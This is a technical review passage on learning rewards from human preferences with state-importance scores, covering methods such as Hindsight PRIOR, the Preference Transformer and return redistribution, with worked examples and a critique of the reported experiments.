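A step therefore matters, by this measure, if it helps to predict the state that comes right after the segment.

To connect prediction with preferences, Verma and Metcalf argue that people judging a behaviour attend only to the parts they need, that these parts summarise the behaviour, and that parts which summarise it also predict what comes next. They cite psychological work on selective attention for the first claim, but the link from summarising to predicting is their own assumption. Some evidence suggests that people attend to something else. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) cites an eye-tracking study of video-game players, who reacted more slowly and moved their eyes more often in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty. That finding links attention to how much is at stake, which can be nothing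 even in a state that makes the next one easy to predict.

Another difficulty is that if the latest state and action are enough to predict the next state, training does little to make the model use earlier steps, however important they were. This may apply to Hindsight PRIOR's robot experiments, where the inputs were the simulator's own state features, such as positions. Verma and Metcalf checked whether earlier steps received attention anyway. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they had the character jump from a platform towards a rope, and found attention on the point of launch. They report similar overlap with important moments in simulated tasks such as opening a window, but they made these checks by eye, on a few known manoeuvres. Verma and Metcalf do not expect the scores to match a person's reward, and they list as a limitation that different people may find different states important.

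### Scores learned from the labels

Several methods estimate which states matter from the preference labels, since these record what people prefer. Verma and Metcalf (2022) trained a second network, which they call a proxy-labelling model, to predict the preference from both segments at once. Each time new labels arrive, this network trains for a few passes on the labels collected so far. They measure a step's importance by the gradient of the predicted label with respect to that step's input, meaning how much the prediction would change if the input changed slightly.

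A person may pick segment A only because something went wrong in B, in which case the steps of A deserve no special credit, so the network reads both segments. The gradients are signed, and in the losing segment the method replaces each positive gradient with the segment's smallest gradient minus that gradient. For example, gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 become −0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. This is meant to give losing steps lower rewards than winning ones, so the result reflects both a step's importance and a guess about whether it was good or bad.

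Zhang and Kashima build importance into the reward model instead. Their reward for a state is

R(s) = w(s) × θ·f(s),

where f(s) is a learned vector describing the state, θ is a learned vector that assigns a value to such descriptions, and w(s) is the output of a weighting network. The importance of a state is the absolute value of w(s). All three parts train together on the preference loss plus two penalties:

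λ₁ Σ |w(s)| + λ₂ Σ (w(s_t) − w(s_{t+1}))².

The first term pushes most states' weights towards zero, on the assumption that only a few states decide a preference. The second penalises changes in importance, not reward, from one time step to the next, because an important event usually lasts several steps. Applying the penalties at full strength from the start drove almost all the weights to zero, so Zhang and Kashima increase them gradually during training.

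The labels alone cannot determine these weights, because a weight of 2 with θ·f(s) = 0.5 gives the same reward as a weight of 0.5 with θ·f(s) = 2. Halving every weight and doubling θ would lower both penalties without changing any reward. The scores are therefore meaningful only relative to one another, and they depend on the penalties and on how training proceeds.

To see what the network had learned, Zhang and Kashima took 60 stretches of play from the Atari game BeamRider, in which a spacecraft shoots at enemies, and inspected the state with the largest absolute weight in each. They judged about 75% of these states to be critical, such as those with an approaching missile or a destroyed ship. In 16.7% the ship was in open space, and in 8.3% the screen flickered but nothing else happened. The network probably gave the flicker a large weight because it also accompanies the destruction of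 a ship, and labels on whole stretches of play provide little basis for telling the two apart.

They also ran a numerical test of whether the highest-scoring states are indispensable. They removed these states from expert demonstrations of four simulated robots, 10% at a time, and trained an agent to imitate what remained. For three of the robots, performance fell considerably after the first 10% was removed, whereas removing 40% at random did no harm. Ranking states by the absolute value of their learned reward worked less consistently, and the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about which robots it affected.

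This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which states are critical, but it may favour scores that vary smoothly. The second penalty makes neighbouring states score alike, so removing the high-scoring states tends to remove them in runs, leaving the imitator without examples for a whole phase of the movement. Removing states at random leaves neighbours that can fill the gaps. Removing runs of the same length at random would be a fairer comparison.

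The method learned rewards about as well as the standard one. Agents trained on its rewards scored higher on nine of 17 datasets, although some of these differences were far smaller than the standard errors. Zhang and Kashima suspect that it does worse when the target reward is dense, because many states then matter.

The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues also learns weights from labels, but each weight depends on the whole segment. A first transformer summarises the segment up to each step. A final attention layer then computes a reward r_t for each step, which it uses as the attention value, and an attention weight from every step to every other. The importance w_t of a step is the average attention weight it receives, and the preference loss uses the weighted sum Σ w_t r_t in place of the ordinary return. Since the weights w_t in a segment sum to 1, the loss compares weighted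 averages of the rewards.

Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, they plotted the importance weights for one successful and one failed segment. The weights spiked when the robot turned right towards the goal and when it flipped over. Agents trained on the learned reward scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a standard reward model and 59 for the benchmark's own reward. The importance weights may explain only part of this gain, because the learned reward can also depend on earlier steps. A recurrent network that uses earlier steps but has no importance weights scored 24, but it differs from the transformer in other ways.

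The weights do not directly affect the agent's training, since the agent receives only r_t. Rewards can therefore still vary in states with low weights, which is the variation a penalty is meant to remove. For example, a step with a weight of 0.001 and a reward of 10 adds only 0.01 to its segment's total, so the labels barely constrain that reward, but an agent that reaches the state receives the full 10.

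Scores of this kind also depend on who supplies the labels. Kim and colleagues found that their own choices often differed from those of a program that added up the benchmark's reward. In AntMaze, for example, a person could see which way the robot was heading, but the program did not use this information. Zhang and Kashima used labels generated from the benchmark's reward, so their weights reflect what matters for that reward. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a few expert demonstrations to the labels and assigns credit based on how similar other behaviour is to the demonstrations.

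### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Hindsight PRIOR and the Preference Transformer treat a large attention weight as a sign that a step influenced the output. Researchers in language processing have disputed this assumption since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations, mainly on text-processing recurrent networks.

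For film reviews, a recurrent network's attention weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For a simpler network that processes every word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes information between positions before applying attention, so a large weight on one word's position may reflect its neighbours.

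Jain and Wallace could also change the weights drastically without changing the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the altered ones on "was", and the network was equally sure that the review was negative. The same can happen in the four-step example, where the doorway and the passage both have a value of 1. Swapping their weights leaves the output at 1.49 but makes the passage look like the most important step.

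Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found but dispute the conclusion they drew from altering the attention weights. Jain and Wallace changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, in a network trained to produce different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a fair test requires training a whole model to attend differently while making the same predictions. In the models they trained this way, the weights could not move as far from the originals. They also argue that one prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding a second set of weights does not discredit the first.

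Their most useful contribution for reward learning is a set of tests. In one, they made all the weights equal. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01, so the learned weights barely affected performance there. In another, they passed the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, that network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, at least on this task. On a dataset about anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well.

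Neither side tested transformers that predict a robot's movements, and Hindsight PRIOR raises additional problems. From a transformer's second layer on, each position already contains information from other steps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) makes the general point that the input to an attention layer need not be the input to the model. Hindsight PRIOR averages attention weights over layers, so it combines weights on different things. Transformers also usually pass each position's own information around the attention layer through a direct connection, and the attention weights don't include that contribution.

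*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to measure how important inputs are, since other methods, such as gradients, exist for that purpose. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), says the dispute over this use of attention is unlikely to end soon.

An engineer can test a given forward model without settling the general question. If the model predicts just as accurately with equal attention weights, its scores carry no useful information. The scores are unreliable if models trained with different random seeds score the same segment very differently. Deleting one step at a time and measuring the change in the prediction gives another score to compare with attention. None of these tests needs a target reward. Passing them would show that a step matters for predicting the next state, but not whether it matters to a person.

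### The gap between the best and worst action

Another approach starts from the agent's choices. A state is critical if choosing badly there costs a lot. The usual formula is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards, and the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. The agent's training often produces an estimate of Q anyway, so the score may need no additional model. Researchers use this gap to choose which moments of an agent's behaviour to show to people.

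Suppose the robot stands in the doorway with six steps left. If it moves on, it reaches the kitchen on the second step and earns 5 in total. If it goes back into the hall, it reaches the kitchen on the fourth step and earns 3. The gap is 2, because the mistake is easy to correct. If the door locked behind the robot when it turned back, it would earn nothing and the gap would be 5.

In the alcove, also with six steps left, the robot can leave at once and earn 5. If it spends a step knocking over the vase first, it earns 4 in the kitchen and loses 20. The gap is 21, so by this measure the alcove is far more important than the doorway.

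That calculation uses the owner's target reward, which the robot does not have. None of the comparisons included the alcove, so a learned reward may well assign zero to breaking the vase. The two actions would then earn 5 and 4, a gap of only 1, which is smaller than the doorway's. The estimate of importance therefore repeats the error it was meant to help correct. If the engineer uses it to decide where the reward should be flat, the penalty will push the reward towards being flat in the alcove, where it most needs to vary.

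An accidental peak in the learned reward can cause the opposite error. It creates a large gap at the states from which the agent can reach it, so those states look critical and escape the penalty. Taking the largest gap for each state across several reward models that all fit the labels gives some protection against missing a critical state. This fails when all the models omit the same thing, and it also lets more accidental peaks escape the penalty. Training a forward model avoids this circularity because the model predicts states without using rewards, although the agent's current policy still determines which states it trains on.

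### Explanations from a language model

Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use a language model's general knowledge to find the causes of an outcome. Their explanatory world model takes a record of events and one event to explain, and returns earlier events with weights between 0 and 1. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 without training it on the tasks, and restricted its answers to events that had occurred. In this method, a state or action matters if it plausibly contributed to the outcome.

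The program then divides a known reward in proportion to the weights. If arriving in the kitchen earned a single reward of 6, and the language model cited the doorway with a weight of 0.9 and the decision to leave the hall with 0.6, the doorway would receive 6 × 0.9/1.5 = 3.6 and the decision 2.4. The program can repeat this for each cited event. If the model cites an earlier event as the reason for passing through the doorway, the 3.6 moves to that earlier event. The total stays the same, and events that the model never cites receive nothing.

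Corcoll and colleagues demonstrate the procedure in Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools. In one episode, the agent received 4 points at the end: 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. The first round moves the points to those three achievements. The second round also assigns points to the steps that made them possible, including placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had received none before. Wood ends up with about 1.7 points because several later achievements depend on it.

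In WordCraft, where the player combines items into new ones, Corcoll and colleagues compared the language model with an explainer that was given the true recipes. On the harder tasks, agents trained with either did almost equally well, while agents trained on the undivided reward learned little. This is good evidence that the language model's explanations were accurate in that game. But WordCraft is based on a published game, so the model may have already known the recipes. Explaining the rewards of a new robot in an unfamiliar building would be harder.

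The method also assumes that the reward is known, but a preference learner has yet to learn it. One could instead ask the language model to explain the person's choice, but the scores would then depend on the model's inference about what the person cared about. The wording of the question also matters. Corcoll and colleagues tried six definitions of a good explanation on a video-recommendation dataset. The definition that most improved predictions of which videos people liked had almost no effect on the order of the top recommendations.

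### The doorway, the screen and the vase

The table gives each approach's expected score when the robot walks to the kitchen and leaves the vase alone. These scores are predictions from how the methods work, and nobody has run the methods in this flat.

| Score | Doorway | Flickering screen | Unbroken vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-model attention | High if the latest observation leaves the robot's position unclear, otherwise possibly low | Low if the flicker is random, high if it follows a pattern | Low |
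| Gradients or weights learned from labels | High if it appears mainly in winning segments | Low with varied labels, high if it often accompanies success or failure | Arbitrary until a comparison includes it |
| Action-value gap | Moderate: 2 in the example | No effect, since it changes no action's value | 21 under the target reward, 1 under a reward that omits breakage |
| Language-model explanation | High as a cause of reaching the kitchen | Low | None, since nothing happened to it |

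The randomly flickering screen is the most favourable case for a forward model. Past flicker does not help to predict future flicker, so attending to it would not improve a well-trained model's predictions. If the screen repeated a sequence of four images, earlier images would predict the next one, even though the owner would care no more about the screen. Scores learned from labels may give weight to the screen because it coincides with something that matters. The robot passes the screen whenever it reaches the kitchen, so the labels may not separate the effect of seeing the screen from that of reaching the kitchen. In BeamRider, the ship's destruction similarly coincided with a flicker.

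Most of these methods also give each step a single score that covers both the screen and the passage, so a high score may be due to the robot's position and not to the screen. A gradient has a separate component for each input, including brightness. It can therefore distinguish the two, as long as the method does not merge the components into one number.

The unbroken vase matters only because the robot could break it. Forward models, labels and explanations depend on what the robot did, so they provide no information about the vase if the robot stays out of the alcove. The action-value gap also covers actions the robot didn't take, but it helps only if the reward already counts the damage. The remedy is to have her label a comparison in which the robot breaks the vase in one segment, perhaps in simulation. Her label would show that the breakage matters to her, and a reward model that fits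 it could then give the alcove a large gap.

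## Putting state importance into the reward loss

Importance scores affect the reward model only through its training loss. An engineer can use them to set a target for each step's reward, to weight the differences between rewards, or to weight the sums that the preference loss compares. Hindsight PRIOR uses the first method, with scores taken from the attention weights of a forward model.

### A target for each step

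Take a segment of T steps. The reward model predicts rewards r₁ to r_T, which sum to the predicted return G. The forward model supplies an importance α_t for each step, and these sum to 1. Verma and Metcalf set the target for step t at α_t G, so the targets divide the predicted return in proportion to importance. The penalty is the mean squared error between rewards and targets:

L_prior = (1/T) Σ (r_t − α_t G)².

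The training loss for a labelled pair is the preference loss plus λ L_prior. Verma and Metcalf describe λ as a constant that puts the two terms on the same scale, and set it to 1,000 for one group of tasks and 5 for another.

The target is the importance multiplied by G, so importance only divides up a total whose size and sign come from the labels. Importance is not used alone because a state can help predict the future without being worth anything.

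Suppose the predicted rewards for a four-step segment are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the importance scores are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The return is 1, so the targets equal the scores:

| Step | Reward | Importance | Target | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The squared errors sum to 0.42, and the penalty is 0.105. If every step had an importance of 0.25, every target would be 0.25 and the penalty would be 0.0275, which is the variance of the rewards within the segment. With uniform importance, then, Hindsight PRIOR's loss is an ordinary penalty on reward variation.

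### Consequences of the formula

When importance differs between steps, the loss does more than smooth rewards. It also pulls the reward of a step with importance near 0 towards a target near 0, whatever the rewards of its neighbours. Two unimportant steps that each have a reward of 5 therefore both receive a large penalty, even though their rewards are equal.

In the three-room flat, this penalty can correct the robot's mistake or reinforce it. Along the owner's preferred segment, the flat model's rewards are 0, 0 and 2, and the bumpy model's are 0, 1.5 and 0.5. If the forward model gives importance scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the penalty is 0.08 for the flat model and 0.98 for the bumpy one, so training favours the model that sends the robot to the kitchen. If it instead gives the window 0.8 and the kitchen 0.1, the penalties are 1.95 and 0.05, and training favours the model that keeps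 the robot at the window. The preference loss is the same for both models, so the labels do not correct the wrong choice.

All targets in a segment also have the same sign, because the importance scores are never negative. Suppose the robot enters the alcove, breaks the vase, walks to the kitchen and stays for two steps. The owner's rewards for the five steps are 0, −20, 0, 1 and 1, for a return of −18. If the importance scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, each step in the kitchen gets a target of −3.6. No importance scores would make the penalty zero for the owner's actual rewards, because some are positive and one is negative. Other segments that include the kitchen but no breakage will have positive targets for the kitchen, so the reward model can only fit a compromise between the positive and negative targets.

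The reward model cannot always match its importance targets, because its input is a single state and action, while importance depends on the whole segment. If the same state and action have a target of 0.6 in one segment and 0.2 in another, the squared error is lowest when the model predicts the average, 0.4.

The penalty also pushes the rewards towards a particular zero point, which has nothing to do with what the owner wants. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the preference loss when segments have equal length, but it does change the penalty. In the four-step example, adding 1 to each reward raises the return to 5, changes the targets to 0.5, 3, 1 and 0.5, and raises the penalty from 0.105 to 1.265. Subtracting 0.35 from each original reward would lower the penalty to 0.02 but make the return negative. As explained earlier, such a constant can change the best policy only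 when episodes vary in length.

How strongly training moves towards that zero point depends on whether the program differentiates through G, which the equation doesn't specify. If it does, an equal shift of all rewards changes the penalty, so training can reduce the penalty by making such a shift. If the program instead treats the targets as fixed numbers during each update, the gradient for an equal shift is zero, because the rewards and the targets have the same sum and the errors add up to zero. Both versions pull the rewards of unimportant steps towards zero.

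### The loss of 2022

The first version of the method used a different formula. Verma and Metcalf turned the rewards into proportions with a softmax, which exponentiates each reward and divides by the total, and compared these with the importance scores:

L_r = Σ α_t log(α_t / p_t), where p_t = exp(r_t) / Σ exp(r_u).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of proportions agree. For the four-step example, the proportions are 0.32, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.21, and the loss is 0.381. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither the proportions nor the loss.

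This loss has a different bias. It favours higher rewards for more important steps, whether those steps are good or bad. It reaches 0 only if the rewards of any two steps in a segment differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their importance scores. A step with a score of 0.6 must therefore have a reward log 6, or about 1.79, higher than a step with a score of 0.1, even if the more important step is the one where the vase breaks. The 2024 targets partly avoid this, because the most important step in a segment with a negative return gets the lowest target.

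A second term partly compensated for the problem by comparing the softmax of the rewards in both segments with the softmax of the proxy-labelling model's adjusted gradients, which favour the winning segment. The full loss added this term and L_r for each of the two segments to the preference loss, and each added term had its own weight.

Verma and Metcalf tested the combination in an 8 × 8 gridworld, where the agent starts in the upper left corner and should reach the lower right one quickly. An artificial labeller always prefers the segment with the lower average distance to the goal. The baseline was PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm for learning from preferences that begins with unsupervised exploration and recomputes the rewards of stored experience as the reward model changes. With segments of eight steps, their method needed 40 comparisons to learn a satisfactory reward and a policy that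 reached the goal, while PEBBLE needed 96. With segments of three or five steps, both methods failed.

The two numbers are weaker evidence about the effect of importance than they appear. To count as satisfactory, a reward had to be negative everywhere and decrease with distance from the goal. After 40 comparisons, PEBBLE's reward already decreased with distance, but it was positive in every cell. Adding a constant to the reward in every cell changes neither the comparison between two segments of equal length nor L_r, so the method must have got the sign right for some other reason, such as the limits that kept its rewards between −1 and 1 or the course of training.

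When Verma and Metcalf forced both reward models to be negative everywhere, both produced an optimal policy. Their method still recovered the target reward better, with a distance of 0.54 against 0.82 on a measure that compares episode returns. If that measure converts correlation to distance as EPIC does, these distances correspond to correlations of 0.42 and −0.34. A reward whose returns correlate negatively with the target's can evidently still lead to the goal in such a small grid, so the gridworld is a weak test of whether a better reward improves the policy.

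### Return redistribution

Hindsight PRIOR's targets come from work on delayed rewards. An agent that learns only at the end of an episode how well it did has to work out which of its steps were responsible. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing the final return among the steps. It trains a recurrent network to predict the return from the steps so far, and sets each step's reward to the change in the prediction. If the prediction starts at 0 and then goes to 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0, the four rewards are 0.2, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.5. They add up to 1, and the third step gets a negative reward because it made a good outcome less likely. In Hindsight PRIOR, no step can get a negative target when the total is positive, because all the targets have the sign of the total.

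Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution does not change which policies are optimal, because each episode's total reward stays the same and so each policy's expected return does too. In the best case, each step's reward already includes the step's full effect on the future, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

Neither benefit carries over automatically to reward learning. The return in RUDDER comes from the environment, but in Hindsight PRIOR the model being trained predicts it. If that prediction is wrong, even a perfect redistribution divides the wrong amount. The penalty is also only one term in the loss, and a reward model that takes one step at a time as input usually can't match all its targets, so a trajectory's total predicted reward may change.

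The uniform case has a history of its own. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, wanted a cheaper way to fit per-step rewards to known returns. Instead of summing the predicted rewards of all T steps, they sum a random sample of K steps and multiply by T/K. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and squaring its error adds the variance of that noise to the loss. They show that the extra term equals

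T² × (variance of the rewards within the episode) × (1/K)(1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)).

The sampling therefore acts as an implicit penalty on variation. In the four-step example, with K = 2, the six possible pairs of steps give estimates of 1.2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Their average is 1, the correct return, and their variance is 0.147. The formula gives the same variance, 16 × 0.0275 × 1/3. When K equals T, the penalty is zero. When K is 1, the whole return must be estimated from one step, and the best solution gives each step an equal share of the return, averaged over the episodes in which the step occurs.

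Ren and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated walking robots that received their return only at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. They compared their method, with K = 64, to a version that subtracts the variance term. The penalised version learned faster and ended with better policies in most tasks, over 30 runs each. Larger samples, which weaken the penalty, generally did better than small ones, though going beyond 64 brought more than a marginal improvement for only one robot. A little smoothing therefore helped, but dividing the return uniformly smoothed too much. They also mention that the penalty makes the training gradients less noisy, so its benefit may not come entirely from smoother rewards.

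The tasks may also suit smoothing. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, measured how closely each step's reward correlates with the next one's in common simulated tasks. The correlation was 0.92 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.88 for the two-legged Walker2d, but 0.02 and 0.01 for two robot-arm tasks, pushing an object and reaching for a point. A preference for similar neighbouring rewards is therefore justified only in the first two. Xiao and Jiao's network learns an uncertainty for each step along with its reward, so steps with unpredictable rewards count less in the fit. If every uncertainty is fixed at 1 and training adds no noise, the loss reduces to the ordinary squared error.

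### Weighting the differences directly

An engineer who only wants unimportant states to have similar rewards can put importance into the weights of a variation penalty:

V = Σ w_ij (r_i − r_j)², with w_ij = (1 − I_i)(1 − I_j).

The sum runs over pairs of states, and I is a state's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight is near 1 if both states are unimportant and 0 if either has an importance of 1. This formula is an illustration, and none of the methods described so far uses it. It has the same form as the penalty of Audiffren and colleagues, who weighted differences in return by how similar two trajectories were. If all the weights are equal, it is proportional to the variance penalty of Ren and colleagues.

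Attention weights need rescaling before they can serve as I. In a segment of 50 steps they average 0.02, so almost every weight w would be close to 1. One fix is to divide each attention weight by the largest one in the segment. In the four-step example, this gives importance scores of 1/6, 1, 1/3 and 1/6, and V is 0.156. Step 2 drops out of the sum, so the labels alone determine its reward, including its sign.

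The four losses react differently when every reward in the example rises by 1:

| Loss | Original rewards | Every reward plus 1 | Condition for a loss of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight PRIOR, given importance | 0.105 | 1.265 | Each reward is its importance times the return |
| Hindsight PRIOR, uniform importance | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | All rewards are equal |
| KL divergence of 2022 | 0.381 | 0.381 | Rewards differ by the log ratio of importance |
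| Weighted differences, V | 0.156 | 0.156 | Unimportant states have equal rewards |

To see how much a bump shrinks under V, take a state whose reward would be Δ without the penalty and k neighbours whose rewards would be 0. Let each neighbour form a pair with that state, all with the same weight w, and let squared distance from the original rewards stand in for the preference loss. If x is the new reward of the state and y that of each neighbour, training minimises

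(x − Δ)² + k y² + λwk (x − y)².

Setting the derivative for y to zero gives y = λw x / (1 + λw), and therefore x − y = x / (1 + λw). The derivative for x gives (x − Δ) + λwk (x − y) = 0. Substituting the first result into the second yields

x = Δ (1 + λw) / (1 + (k + 1)λw).

For the window's bump of 1.5 and two neighbours, λw = 0.1 leaves 1.27 at the window and raises each neighbour to 0.12, λw = 1 gives 0.75 and 0.375, and λw = 10 gives 0.53 and 0.48. The penalty spreads the reward but keeps the total at 1.5, so however strong it is, it cannot reduce the bump below the group's average, Δ/(k + 1). With 99 neighbours, that average would be 0.015, too small to attract the robot for long. With two, a strong penalty leaves the robot little reason to prefer the window to its neighbours, but all three places now have more reward than they should.

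The calculation assumes that the labels tie every state equally strongly to its original reward, but often they don't. If no label supports the bump, the penalty can flatten it completely without worsening the fit, as happens to the window when the penalty covers only the hall and the window. If no label keeps the neighbours at 0, their rewards can rise to match the bump instead.

The formula also applies to correct rewards. If the scores wrongly mark the kitchen as unimportant, its reward of 2 shrinks to 0.71 when λw is 10 and k is 2. If they wrongly mark an unimportant state as important, a false bump there stays in place. Hindsight PRIOR can do worse in that case, because a high target can create a bump at a state where the labels had left the reward flat.

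### Results on nine tasks

In 2024, Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six tasks from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm handles objects such as drawers and windows, and three from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies walk or run. A program supplied the preference labels by adding up each task's hand-written reward, and it made no errors in the main comparison. They compared Hindsight PRIOR with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, and with three other extensions of PEBBLE. SURF adds labels that the reward model itself predicts with confidence, RUNE directs exploration to where the reward is uncertain, and MRN takes account of how well the agent's value estimates perform on the preference data. On each task, every method received the same number of labels.

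The score compares each agent with one trained on the target reward. At each point in training, the first agent's success rate or return is divided by the second's, and the score is the average of these ratios over the whole of training. It therefore combines how fast an agent learns with how well it ends up. The average was 0.66 on MetaWorld, against 0.53 to 0.56 for the rivals, and 0.59 on the control suite, against 0.48 to 0.55. These are means over five random seeds:

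| Task | Hindsight PRIOR | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Window open | 0.55 | 0.45 (SURF) |
| Door open | 0.65 | 0.62 (PEBBLE) |
| Drawer open | 0.68 | 0.59 (PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE) |
| Sweep into | 0.69 | 0.62 (MRN) |
| Button press | 0.69 | 0.67 (RUNE) |
| Door unlock | 0.68 | 0.64 (SURF) |
| Walker walk | 0.60 | 0.66 (SURF) |
| Cheetah run | 0.51 | 0.46 (MRN) |
| Quadruped walk | 0.65 | 0.66 (PEBBLE) |

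In Verma and Metcalf's own results, their method scored clearly below SURF on walker walk and slightly below PEBBLE on quadruped walk, although they write that it matches or exceeds the baselines on every task. They also report that it recovers 20% more reward on MetaWorld and 15% more on the control suite. These figures are consistent with a comparison to the average baseline. Compared with the best baseline in each group, the advantage is about 18% on MetaWorld and 7% on the control suite.

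Verma and Metcalf's method made learning much faster on some tasks. Its agents opened a door with 100% success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for competing methods. Labels arrive on a fixed schedule during training, so fewer steps also mean fewer labels. The summary in the conference proceedings states that the method reached 80% success with half the data, but the full text gives half as the most favourable case.

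The significance tests are hard to interpret. Verma and Metcalf ran paired t-tests and report p-values below 0.05 for all eight comparisons, but they do not explain what they paired. A paired test on n pairs has n − 1 degrees of freedom. The reported t- and p-values together imply 7 degrees of freedom for MetaWorld and 8 for the control suite, and therefore eight pairs and nine pairs. These counts match neither the number of tasks (six in MetaWorld, three in the control suite) nor the number of runs (30 and 15, at five seeds per task).

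When the published scores are paired by task, the advantage is significant at the 0.05 level on MetaWorld (four p-values between 0.002 and 0.014) but not on the control suite (from 0.06 for RUNE to 0.64 for SURF). The control suite's three tasks are too few to establish an average advantage of this size, particularly since another method did better on two of them.

Verma and Metcalf also made the labeller give wrong answers for 10%, 20% or 40% of the pairs. Hindsight PRIOR outperformed PEBBLE at every error rate, and did better with 20% wrong labels than PEBBLE did with none. A plausible reason is that the importance scores come from the agent's experience, not the labels, so wrong labels cannot corrupt them. However, this test covered only the window-opening task, where Hindsight PRIOR's lead over PEBBLE was already among its largest. Lengthening the segments from 50 to 200 steps made little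 difference to either method. Adding SURF's extra labels to Hindsight PRIOR brought no real improvement.

### What produces the gain

To test whether smoothing alone explained part of the advantage, Verma and Metcalf replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, which turns the loss into the variance penalty. This performed about as well as PEBBLE, and marginally better on some tasks, so smoothness within a segment explains little of the gain. A similar penalty clearly helped Ren and colleagues, but they fitted rewards to the known return of each episode, whereas the labels here record only which of two segments was better.

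Hindsight PRIOR's gains might also come from knowledge of the environment's dynamics. The researchers trained a version of the reward model with a bisimulation loss in place of L_prior. Two states are bisimilar if they earn the same reward and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar, and the loss trains the network to represent states so that the distances between them reflect bisimilarity. The loss used the model's own predicted rewards, so early errors in the rewards could also distort the distances. This version did somewhat better than PEBBLE but worse than Hindsight PRIOR, so the dynamics seem to help mainly through the importance scores.

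Verma and Metcalf next tried to exaggerate the differences in attention. They rescaled the weights in each segment to run from 0 to 1 and applied a softmax, which they describe as amplifying the weights. Agents did about as well as before. But with inputs between 0 and 1, a softmax can make the largest weight at most 2.72 times the smallest, so the formula sharpens the weights only if they were already nearly uniform. In the four-step example, it flattens importance scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.17, 0.46, 0.21 and 0.17. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stronger contrasts are unnecessary. If Verma and Metcalf ran the formula as printed, the result suggests that targets differing by a factor of less than three are enough for the full gain.

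In a further experiment, λ was so large that the penalty overwhelmed the preference loss, and the agent learned nothing useful. The algebra predicts this, because rewards of zero everywhere minimise the penalty, and so does any positive or negative multiple of the importance scores. The penalty constrains how a return is divided among states, but not which segment should have the higher return.

These experiments lack a more informative control, which would shuffle the attention weights among the steps of each segment. Shuffling would keep the weights' spread but destroy their connection to the states. Uniform weights remove both the spread and the connection, along with the pull towards zero and the preferred zero point. If shuffled weights did as well as the real ones, the gain would come from those side effects of the formula. The case that state importance explains the gain would be much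 stronger if shuffled weights did no better than uniform ones.

### Weighting the preference sum

The preference loss can also account for state importance without an extra term. Like the Preference Transformer, *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two segments by their weighted reward sums Σ w_t r_t instead of their returns, but it takes the weights from expert demonstrations. For each step, it searches the demonstrations for the most similar state-action pair and computes the distance d_t to that pair. The weight w_t is exp(−d_t/τ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over the segment, so a small τ concentrates the weight on the steps closest to the expert's.

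With one demonstration and either 100 or 200 labels, the method had the highest success rate on six of eight MetaWorld tasks. The largest gain was in closing a box, where it succeeded in 46.8% of attempts, compared with 1.6% for a standard reward model. The other methods in this comparison learned from preferences alone, so some of the advantage may come from the expert demonstration.

The weighted sum uses the labels mainly to fit the rewards of important steps, which leaves the rewards of the other steps almost unconstrained. The variation penalty V constrains those remaining rewards and leaves the important ones to be fitted to the labels. An engineer can use both together.

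The box-closing task also produced evidence against the assumption that learned rewards are too bumpy. The standard model's rewards were almost flat within a segment and did not single out the moments that mattered. Gao and colleagues, who designed the search-based method, blame the preference loss, though they overstate the problem when they say it stops separating two returns once the preferred segment's return is higher. The gradient shrinks gradually, from 0.27 when the preferred return is higher by 1 to 0.12 at a difference of 2 and 0.007 at 5. Their main point still holds, because a difference of only 0.04 per step adds up to 2 over 50 steps, so a reward model can fit the labels well without finding the decisive step. A uniform variance penalty would flatten such a model's rewards further.

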